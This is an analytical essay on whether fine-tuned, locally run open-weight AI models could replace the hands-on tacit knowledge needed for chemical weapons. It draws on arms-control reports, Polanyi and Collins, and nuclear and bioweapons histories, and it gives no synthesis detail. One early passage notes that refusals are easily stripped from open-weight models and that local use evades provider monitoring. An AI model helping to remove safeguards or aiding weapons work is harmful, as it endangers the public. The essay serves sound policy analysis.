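# Can fine-tuned local AI models supply the hands-on skill that dangerous chemistry requires?

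## The claim and the steps it depends on

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People usually learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. Explicit knowledge is written down in words, symbols or diagrams, so anyone can copy it without meeting its author. Chemists need both, because they work from explicit, published procedures but rely on a mostly tacit sense of when a procedure is going wrong.

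The distinction matters for arms control because a shortage of tacit knowledge has helped keep chemical weapons out of most people's reach. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty against these weapons. In March 2026, one of its working groups listed the need for hands-on experience among the historical constraints on making highly toxic chemicals illicitly. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also warns that software for planning chemical syntheses and automated laboratories may reduce that need.

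Could an AI model that a person downloads, trains a little further on a narrow field of chemistry and runs on their own computer replace hands-on experience? Security researchers have begun to take the broader risk of AI-assisted attacks seriously. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now consider a major chemical, biological or cyber attack with AI help a credible concern. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, describes a growing risk from malicious non-state groups using freely available models, and finds that policy has not kept up.

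### Language models, open weights and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that has learned to process and produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, developers begin setting these numbers through pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

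Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. The claim depends heavily on whether the examples teach the model something new or mostly change how it answers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. (People often call these models "open source", though most developers who release weights keep back the training data and code.) A local model is one that runs on the user's own hardware. Many people have good reasons to run models locally, such as keeping medical or commercial data off other companies' servers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines, and many people run local models without changing them. The claim about dangerous chemistry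 combines fine-tuning, which is supposed to supply the competence, with local use, which prevents an outside company from monitoring what the user does.

Each request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, where the provider can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. In 2025 several major developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Most of these protections are lost when someone downloads a model and runs it locally. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that refusals are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one. The developer also cannot recall the weights or make anyone install a corrected version. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual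 users, but a motivated person can look for a copy elsewhere.

Keeping the best models closed also offers little protection, since the same report put leading open-weight models less than a year behind leading closed ones. For a local model, the remaining protection is mostly the difficulty of the work and of getting what it requires. If the model could also replace hands-on training, one of those barriers would weaken, and no company would be able to notice.

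### What the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Under Article I, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, each member state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also undertakes never to make military preparations to use them, or to assist or encourage anyone else in a prohibited activity. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty, explains that member states must also ensure at home that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes.

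Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant that takes part in producing one. Both count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection, and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals also count. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, are for verification, and an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone means to use it as one. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion.

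That definition does not cover knowledge. A file of model weights is not a toxic chemical or a munition. Whether a chemical is lawful depends on intent, which can't be determined from a page of chemistry that a drug company and a poisoner might both read. The treaty's members also want peaceful chemical knowledge to circulate, and the Indian authority's *Fundamental Provisions* records their wish to promote the exchange of scientific and technical information. The OPCW working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

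Explosives mostly fall outside the Convention because they injure by blast rather than by poisoning. They are still dangerous chemistry in the ordinary sense, and people who write about AI and skill use them as examples in their arguments.

### Four steps

For a fine-tuned local model to replace hands-on skill, four things have to be true:

1. The knowledge exists in recorded form.
2. Training puts it into the model.
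3. The user can draw it out, and can recognise errors in what comes out.
4. The user can act on it with their own hands.

The claim depends on all four steps, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable step. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, which is easy to forget when a model gets an impressive test score.

**The claim assumes that the hands-on knowledge has been recorded.** Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks much of it has not. She argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a protocol leaves out some of what its writers knew, because it holds only what they could express in words or formulas. If she is right, more training data of the same sort will not close the gap. A model might infer some of what the documents leave out, as a good chemist can by comparing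 several accounts of the same work, but somebody would have to test those guesses.

**Whether the model learns it.** A document may never reach a model, because some documents are secret and developers can filter sensitive material out of the training data. A user might try to restore missing material by fine-tuning, but only with material they already have. It is unclear what the model would then add to reading the documents, though it might save time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models let novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches do. That is an advantage, but finding information faster is different from gaining hands-on skill.

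The claim also depends on the user being able to get the guidance out of the model and check it. Language models still produce false statements, which can have the same confident tone as true ones, and the people who most need a model's help are the least able to check its answers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a person without a grounding in the field can't evaluate the guidance, and she points to experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss.

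The reply is that better models leave fewer errors to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and takes this as a sign that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. But the study was a benchmark, which scored the model on a fixed set of questions without anyone doing lab work. It is good evidence that the model could answer those questions, but it didn't test whether a novice with a failed experiment would have known what to ask.

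**Whether the user can do the work.** Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even error-free instructions add only explicit knowledge, not laboratory skill. The OPCW working group was enthusiastic about using AI-driven virtual reality simulation to train its inspectors, but found that it could not entirely replace physical training because some practical skills require hands-on practice. The group was assessing inspector training rather than chatbots and synthesis, so the comparison is loose. It is still relevant because the group's members are chemical weapons specialists judging what their own people can learn without hands-on practice.

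In practice, the user checks an answer and acts on it at the same time. Laboratory work often fails at first, so the user tries something, describes the result to the model and tries again. The model has only what the user notices and reports, and noticing the right thing is part of the skill the user lacks. A camera might help with that, and an automated laboratory might take over some of the handling. Both would change the last step more than any amount of extra text.

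All this concerns novices. A trained chemist already has the hands-on skill and needs a model only for what they don't know or would take a long time to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement among experts about whether AI mainly makes such people more efficient or brings in newcomers. It is much easier to believe that a model can help a chemist than that it can replace a chemist's training, but evidence that it can help is often quoted as support for the stronger claim.

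Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with other tools such as internet search. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not. Much of the relevant information is already online, so a model could reproduce all of it correctly and do very well on a benchmark, yet provide hardly any uplift.

Evidence of either kind is limited for chemical weapons. Evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones, and a realistic uplift study on weapons could itself breach national security law or the Convention. Researchers often measure performance on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and then have to argue that the results apply to both.

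### Barriers that knowledge does not remove

If all four steps held, the user would have the competence of a trained person, but trained people who want chemical weapons still face obstacles. The OPCW working group lists access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains alongside tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise reports that some experts think equipment and regulated materials remain significant challenges for novices. Software can give advice about these obstacles but doesn't remove them.

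The risk of detection is another barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of an inspection or police activity alone could lead a biological programme to pause work or move its equipment. Her account also suggests that these barriers are linked to skill. Export controls push a covert programme towards whatever materials and technology it can get, which may not suit its needs or work together. Making them work takes further research and exposes gaps in the programme's knowledge. Secrecy has a similar effect, because organising people to hide a programme also tends to stop them learning from one another. Her cases are biological, and living agents are unusually sensitive to disruption, so the effect may be weaker in chemistry. But if it holds there at all, a novice needs more skill to work in hiding than in a well-supplied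 laboratory, and a model would have more skill to replace.

### Two positions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that skill is the lasting barrier, because the knowledge that makes technical work succeed is held by people, teams and organisations, and documents do not convey it, whether a person or an AI writes them. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that language models can describe the elements of success in words, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

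A Belfer Center assessment of AI and biology also supports the second view. It holds that language models and open-source biological tools can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge" that once took decades to acquire. The second view bears directly on local use because one of the three models that Brent and McKelvey questioned, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has open weights. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

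Both sides write about biology, although one of Brent and McKelvey's main examples comes from chemistry, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex syntheses to make an explosive. They disagree at the first step, over how much of a skilled person's knowledge can be written down. If nearly all of it can, better models and training data should keep lowering the barrier. But a model could answer every written question correctly and still leave its user unable to do the work if an essential part of that knowledge can't be written down.

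## What tacit knowledge is and how much of it words can carry

The dispute over how much of a skilled person's knowledge can be written down goes back to Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who named tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually can't explain how, and may even hold a wrong theory of balance.

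Physics can supply the missing explanation. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives it as a formula. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α has to steer into a curve on that side, and the radius r of the curve depends on the angle and on the speed v:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

A cyclist stays balanced by steering in curves, which must be wider at higher speeds and tighter when the bicycle tips further. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. Polanyi calls such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

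His explanation is that a cyclist focuses on the road while relying on dozens of small muscular movements without attending to them. Shifting attention to the movements disrupts them, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and freezes. So even an accurate list of the movements is hard to use while making them.

Polanyi thought that recognising things works the same way. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to them until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Pictures help, but they are not always enough. Polanyi describes how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

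Text is still useful. Polanyi also imagines someone who has never seen a car but has memorized a driving manual. That person can match the parts to the illustrations, sit at the wheel, try the instructions and begin learning to drive. Practice gradually turns the text into skill, and the example includes no instructor.

### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

Polanyi argued mostly from everyday examples and psychology experiments. The sociologist Harry Collins went into laboratories to see how scientists pass on a skill. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was convenient to study. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. There could also be no dispute about whether a laser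 worked, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021).

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later the North American scientists from whom the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited a place with a working laser, telephoned its builders or exchanged staff with it. Many failed after the first visit and had to go back. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

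Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both failed. A language model is in a similar position, since it is trained on written accounts and has no hands-on experience. But two anecdotes from the 1970s can't settle what a model can do, and a model is trained on far more accounts than either of those people had.

Some of what the builders lacked could have been put into words, but the laboratories were competing. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth, and early articles served mainly to claim priority. Even laboratories that shared freely did not know which features mattered. One British group lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to machine metal parts to a precise mathematical profile, while another filed them roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium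 banister rail. Collins also warned that his case was unusually well suited to his argument, because the field was too new for anyone to have learned it during training. He did not claim that building from text was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, and an American group had set out to follow it, starting with a telephone call to its authors.

In the Physics Today interview, Collins explains that many of the failed copies had a wire that was too long, so the knowledge their builders lacked can now be stated in a sentence. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, too far from the part it fed, while people who had seen a working laser copied its awkward metal frame, which held the component close to that part.

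It is not clear that anyone had this knowledge at the time. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, points out that the successful builders copied the short wire without knowing that its length mattered. The information was in the apparatus. A language model in 1971 could not have found this detail in the literature. A model that was good at physics might still have guessed it, much as an experienced member of the Canadian laboratory worked out that another group's success depended on a component everyone thought unimportant.

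### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins admits in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that his earlier writings conflated three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective. They differ in how hard they are to put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins puts much of what the laser builders knew in this category. An editorial in Nature describes Western researchers who were trying to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire cylinders hanging from fine threads. In their papers, the Russians mentioned a fatty film on the thread but were less forthcoming about where the grease came from. After years of trying lubricants, the Western group learned that one of the Russians would run the thread across the bridge of his nose or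 behind his ear. The editorial describes this as know-how that passes only through direct contact, but readers can learn it from the editorial itself.

Text, a picture or a telephone call can therefore supply relational knowledge, and a person practising alone may eventually stumble on it. But somebody has to notice a detail before they can pass it on, and trying to copy a piece of work is one way to make people notice. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, watched psychologists repeat earlier studies and found that the attempt forced them to think about the role of skill and experience.

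Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the trained body and senses, such as balancing on a bicycle, touch-typing, pipetting steadily or judging a sample by eye. Collins thinks that people could in principle explain this too, and that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a machine's ability to type doesn't change what a human typist knows. The objection is right for a person hoping to learn from a model, because an explanation complete enough to program a machine can still fail to teach a person to ride. Text and pictures can tell a learner what to practise and what a mistake looks like, but the skill comes only with practice.

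Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it through traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of whether a loaf is good enough, because that standard belongs to the people who make and eat bread. Collins sees no way to make such knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. People acquire it by living or working among those who already have it.

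Language models complicate this part of the theory. Nobody has written down all the rules for using English, yet models trained on English text follow them very well. Models can evidently learn a community's unwritten standards from text when those standards govern writing. It is less clear how much of chemists' sense of an acceptable result appears in their writing.

Skills usually mix all three kinds, and a learner can't easily tell them apart because each seems to come from spending time with someone skilled. So the laser study supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. It shows that contact with a skilled person was necessary in 1971, but much of what passed during that contact was relational knowledge, which somebody could later have written down.

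### The case that a model can say it

Brent and McKelvey, whose argument the RAND Corporation published in final form in December 2025, want assessors to stop assuming that tacit knowledge protects anyone. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic summary of their paper, they define tacit knowledge as whatever bears on a technical project and is hard to articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone articulates it. They break the supposedly tacit part of a project into separate capabilities and conclude that a model could put useful guidance into words for each one, including performing technical procedures.

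Besides the Norwegian case and their dialogues with three models from 2024, Brent and McKelvey point to past efforts to document laboratory work in full.

They are surely right about relational knowledge. A model also has an advantage over a journal article because the reader can ask it questions. The laser builders made some of their telephone calls to check a figure or ask about something that no article explained.

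Their argument depends heavily on their definition, though. If knowledge stops being tacit once someone has described it, describing a procedure seems to remove the barrier, even though the reader still can't perform it. Polanyi addressed a version of this problem in 1962 when he discussed motion studies, which break a skilled action into its elementary movements. He accepted that such studies can identify the movements and may help in training. But he argued that nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments, because the learner also has to discover the knack of coordinating them, which the teacher can't pass on in words.

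Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that people who expect stepwise instructions and troubleshooting advice to overcome the barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly. Any written protocol reflects the equipment and expertise of the laboratory that produced it, so a user elsewhere has to adapt it to their own. A model could help with some of that adaptation if the user could describe the local conditions well enough, but that requires knowing which details to mention.

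### Whether a description replaces practice or shortens it

It would be enough for Brent and McKelvey's argument if a motivated person with good instructions could practise alone until they succeeded, like Polanyi's driver with the manual. The important question is therefore whether words can replace the teacher, not whether they can replace practice.

How much of this knowledge words can carry probably depends on how clearly people can see their mistakes. A learner driver sees at once that the car is drifting. The laser builders knew at once that they had failed, but not why, and a good diagnostician would have helped them a great deal. A model might provide that help to someone who could describe the failure properly. In some work, even success is hard to recognise. When Collins went on to study gravitational-wave physicists, he could not tell who had a working detector, because the physicists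 themselves disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything.

Good instructions presumably also reduce how much practice a person needs, but the size of that reduction has to be measured. Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge* proposes, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that explanations alone cannot teach expertise and that a large library of examples with context could speed up learning.

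### Putting tutors' habits into words

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, a recent experiment on how tutors respond when a young pupil makes a mistake in mathematics. They used real typed tutoring conversations, each ending in a mistake, with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. To represent what experts could articulate about their own skill, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors about how they decide what to say.

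Cho and colleagues then gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. For comparison, they had it write one list without the conversations, and another from the conversations but with exactly three steps, the same number as in the experts' guide.

The researchers recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups each received one of the guides, and the fifth received none. Everyone saw the same three worked examples, then wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers measured how far the novices fell short of experts replying to the same mistakes.

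| Guidance the novices received | Participants | Estimated gap to experts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's three steps, drawn from conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Model's steps in free form, drawn from conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

The free-form steps drawn from conversations beat the experts' own guide by about half a point, which is unlikely to be chance. The estimated gap between the novices and the experts disappeared, although the margin of error runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the novices may still have been somewhat worse or somewhat better than the experts. The result suggests that what experts can't explain can sometimes still be put into words, because a model given enough of the experts' replies could describe the habits in them better than the experts had.

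But the model's findings were fairly modest. Nearly all of its advantage over the experts' guide was in the caring score, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's second step was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' guide, encouragement was one item in a long list of strategies.

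In a companion test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Its replies scored about as high overall with general teaching tips from two university sources as with the extracted steps, although the extracted steps were clearly better on usefulness. So some of the improvement didn't require the experts' tacit knowledge. The scores also deserve some caution, because on a sample of replies the model's ratings correlated with those of eight experienced tutors at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

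The method also needs a capable model. Two Claude models from 2025 gave broadly the same results as GPT-4o when they wrote the replies. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, did no better with the steps it had extracted than with no guidance.

For laboratory skill, the main limit is that this kind of tutoring consists of words. The transcript contained the experts' whole performance, and the novices only had to write a sentence or two. They could already write an encouraging sentence, and the guide indicated when to do so. Nobody had to train their hands or learn to see something new. Cho and colleagues also note that they studied a single, fairly structured activity and looked only at short-term effects.

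### Recording what laboratory workers do

Repeating this with laboratory work would first require a record of what skilled people do at the bench, because written protocols leave much of it out. A start-up called Transfyr is trying to make one. In its laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, scientists wear small cameras on headbands and quietly narrate their work into microphones while AI models write a description of every few seconds of video (New York Times, 2026).

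The system has already detected at least one habit that a technician didn't know she had. Charlie Low, who has a reputation for "magic hands", was extracting RNA from cells, a routine procedure in biology. She was starting her timer late, so one step ran for 120 seconds instead of 90, and the extra time improved the result. She could not have put this in a protocol or mentioned it in an interview. It can now be written down as an instruction that anyone can follow, as with the short wire in the laser.

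Collins told the newspaper he was optimistic about the project because molecular biology is a mature field, but he doubted it would reveal much where scientists still disagree about the basics. Brian Nosek, an expert on replication at the University of Virginia, wants the company to prove that its system helps. He suggests tracking half the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing their progress with that of the rest. His test would show whether recordings help people who are already trained. Testing whether recordings can replace training would require giving the resulting instructions to beginners and watching them try the work.

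## What nuclear and biological weapons programmes show about skill

Several countries have in effect run a rough version of that test by trying to build nuclear weapons with help from another country's documents. They had far more money and talent than any beginner. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, examined these attempts in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

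MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted to know whether the world could ever lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. The conventional answer was no, because nobody can undo a discovery. They agreed that explicit knowledge is permanent once enough copies exist. But tacit knowledge decays without practice and can die with the last people who have it. For example, some archaeologists believe they have recovered the lost skill of making Stone Age flint tools, but they had to work it out for themselves and can't be sure that they do it as their ancestors did.

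Whether the same could happen to nuclear weapons depends on how much the work relies on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence in the first atomic bomb project, interviews with weapons designers and the history of how the weapons spread.

### What physics left out

In 1942 the physicists planning the first atomic bomb expected its design to be a small job. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from work originally planned for other sites, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

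This doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. The physicists might just have needed explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the historical record was evidence against this explanation, but they admitted that historians had not studied it with this question in mind.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, mostly American, bear on the question more directly, though they covered only unclassified matters. By then designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that these were not enough. One said that the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. The designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for what would work and which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to put all this into a classified textbook but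 gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic." A newcomer with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only 50 to 70 fully experienced designers, depending on the estimate.

The designers' judgement was also collective. Senior designers passed it on by working beside junior ones, and colleagues intensively reviewed every design before it went into production. The factories relied on similar judgement from their workers, who learned how to fill the gaps in specifications that were never complete.

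Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to claim that computers could not replace experience. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had some interest in arguing that programs were enough.

One episode suggests that even experts can trust a model too far when they cannot test it. The United States voluntarily stopped nuclear tests for about three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained grew more confident in their computer programs, which they had checked against earlier tests. One interviewee recalled people starting to believe "the codes are absolutely true". A later test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

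### Copies that turned into reinventions

If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with good documents and the right materials should find copying a weapon much easier than inventing one. If tacit knowledge matters, the country has to recreate the missing skills, which may take as long as it did the first time, and its copy may differ from the original.

The Soviet bomb project is a good test because it had documents from the American project but nobody who had worked on it. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, which the Soviet team decided to copy. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people for his first design centre, and an official wondered why he needed so many. He turned out to need many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work".

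Britain knew the design and had more than twenty scientists, including Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos. When an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They still had to repeat most of it, because none of them had worked in every area and they knew what the finished product should be like but not how to make it. They changed the design twice, so they ended up with a different weapon instead of the copy they had intended.

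MacKenzie and Spinardi give these approximate dates for the first five countries to test a weapon:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Personal contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None existed | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
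| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

Every later programme took longer than the original. China got broader technical help from the Soviet Union, but its scientists remembered the visiting weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, proven design, which Pakistan still took years to master.

The table shows that the Soviet Union finished faster with documents than Britain did with people, which counts against the view that personal contact is decisive. But it doesn't show that contact was useless, because Britain had fewer resources and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. The dates alone are weak evidence, since they also include the time each country spent producing nuclear material, which usually cost far more than designing the weapon.

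America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in California in 1952, didn't have to produce its own material, and its staff could read the Los Alamos records. Even so, their first two tests failed and they had no success until 1955. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis calls this an excellent example of how hard the work is even with full access to the documents. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its ambitious designs may explain the failures as much as missing skill does.

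A newer programme can also buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as a test of whether that removes the need for skill. Iraq's nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a thorough search of the published literature and extensive purchases from Western companies. It still had no weapon by 1991, and an assessment they quote identifies a lack of skilled personnel as its main weakness. Skill was only part of the explanation, because an Israeli air raid destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and forced the programme onto a harder route to a weapon.

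### What "uninvention" means

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might disappear. A country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them, even if it had all the old documents. It could succeed, but the work would take long enough that other countries might notice in time.

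They qualified this in three ways. Unlike the first programme, a future one would know that the task is possible, and it could avoid some dead ends. It could also draw on related skills in civilian nuclear power and conventional military work. Finally, every known programme had aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so a group that wanted only one crude weapon might need much less skill. That August, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. They thought that South Africa had to some extent taken this route.

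Skill may also matter more at some stages than at others. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the transition faster than it had, and the designers seemed more confident that explicit knowledge was enough for that step.

Later work gives tacit knowledge a smaller role in disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of this knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling the institutions, materials and ideas that sustain the complex.

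### Biological programmes and the people who ran them

Biology should be a harder test for the view that skill is a barrier, because much of the equipment has peaceful uses and is easy to buy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this has misled governments. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says analysts borrowed their methods from assessments of nuclear weapons, where access to rare material is a major obstacle. When they found no such obstacle in biology, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

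She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, as well as technicians, managers and administrators. They found that success in civilian biology did not carry over directly to weapons work. When the Soviet Union opened a centre called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists. Even with training from specialists at another weapons facility, the virologists needed about five years to learn the work. American scientists, who had no earlier programme to learn from, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

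She also noticed that the veterans changed their opinions as they talked. A Russian scientist first told her that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked him to go through the whole process, he mentioned something else the group would need to know at each stage, and he eventually decided that it wasn't so simple. American veterans did the same. Experts can easily forget what they once had to learn, so their first estimate of a task's difficulty may be too low. But an interviewer who asks for every difficulty will hear about many, including some that may not matter to a group with modest aims.

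Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that even information and expertise together do not guarantee success, because a programme's ability to use them depends on intangible factors. She developed the argument in a 2014 book. Introducing a discussion of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, divide these factors into internal and external ones. The internal factors include how managers organise the work, whether they rule by trust or fear, and whether specialists from different fields can understand one another. The external factors include foreign help, money and political support.

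The two largest bioweapons programmes went wrong in different ways. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led staff to focus on following procedure, and some faked results. The American programme had no unified management, was repeatedly reorganised and was seldom a high political priority. The chapter titles in *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) describe the Soviet programme as "failed integration" and the American one as "scientific progress, operational failure".

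Secrecy kept colleagues from learning from one another, and a lack of continuity could also set a programme back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experience with one biological agent helps little with another, so a programme that switches agents after a failure loses much of what it has learned.

Moving a few experts may not solve the problem, either. Eden describes research by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who found that some of an organisation's knowledge lies in how its people, tasks and tools are arranged. An arrangement that works in one place may not work in another. If they are right, even a complete account of what each person knows would leave out part of what the team can do.

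Kathleen Vogel, who has collaborated with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, studied the people who assess these threats. Her book covers Soviet anthrax work, the mobile laboratories that American analysts attributed to Iraq, and two experiments in synthetic genomics (building genetic material from scratch). She uses these cases to show how social factors in laboratories, organisations and politics shaped American assessments, according to *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Georgia Tech's announcement of a talk she gave there. Patel, who wrote up the talk, reports Vogel's argument that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge the work requires. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a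 militarily useful weapon.

### The recurring forecast of de-skilling

"De-skilling" is the idea that a new technology will let people with little training do what once took experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the belief that biological weapons are easy to make to American intelligence statements of the mid-1980s, which officials of both parties then repeated for decades. Advances in biotechnology have renewed predictions of de-skilling several times since. Scientists learned to copy DNA in large amounts in the 1980s, began to treat biology as a branch of engineering around 2000, and gained a precise gene-editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, in 2012.

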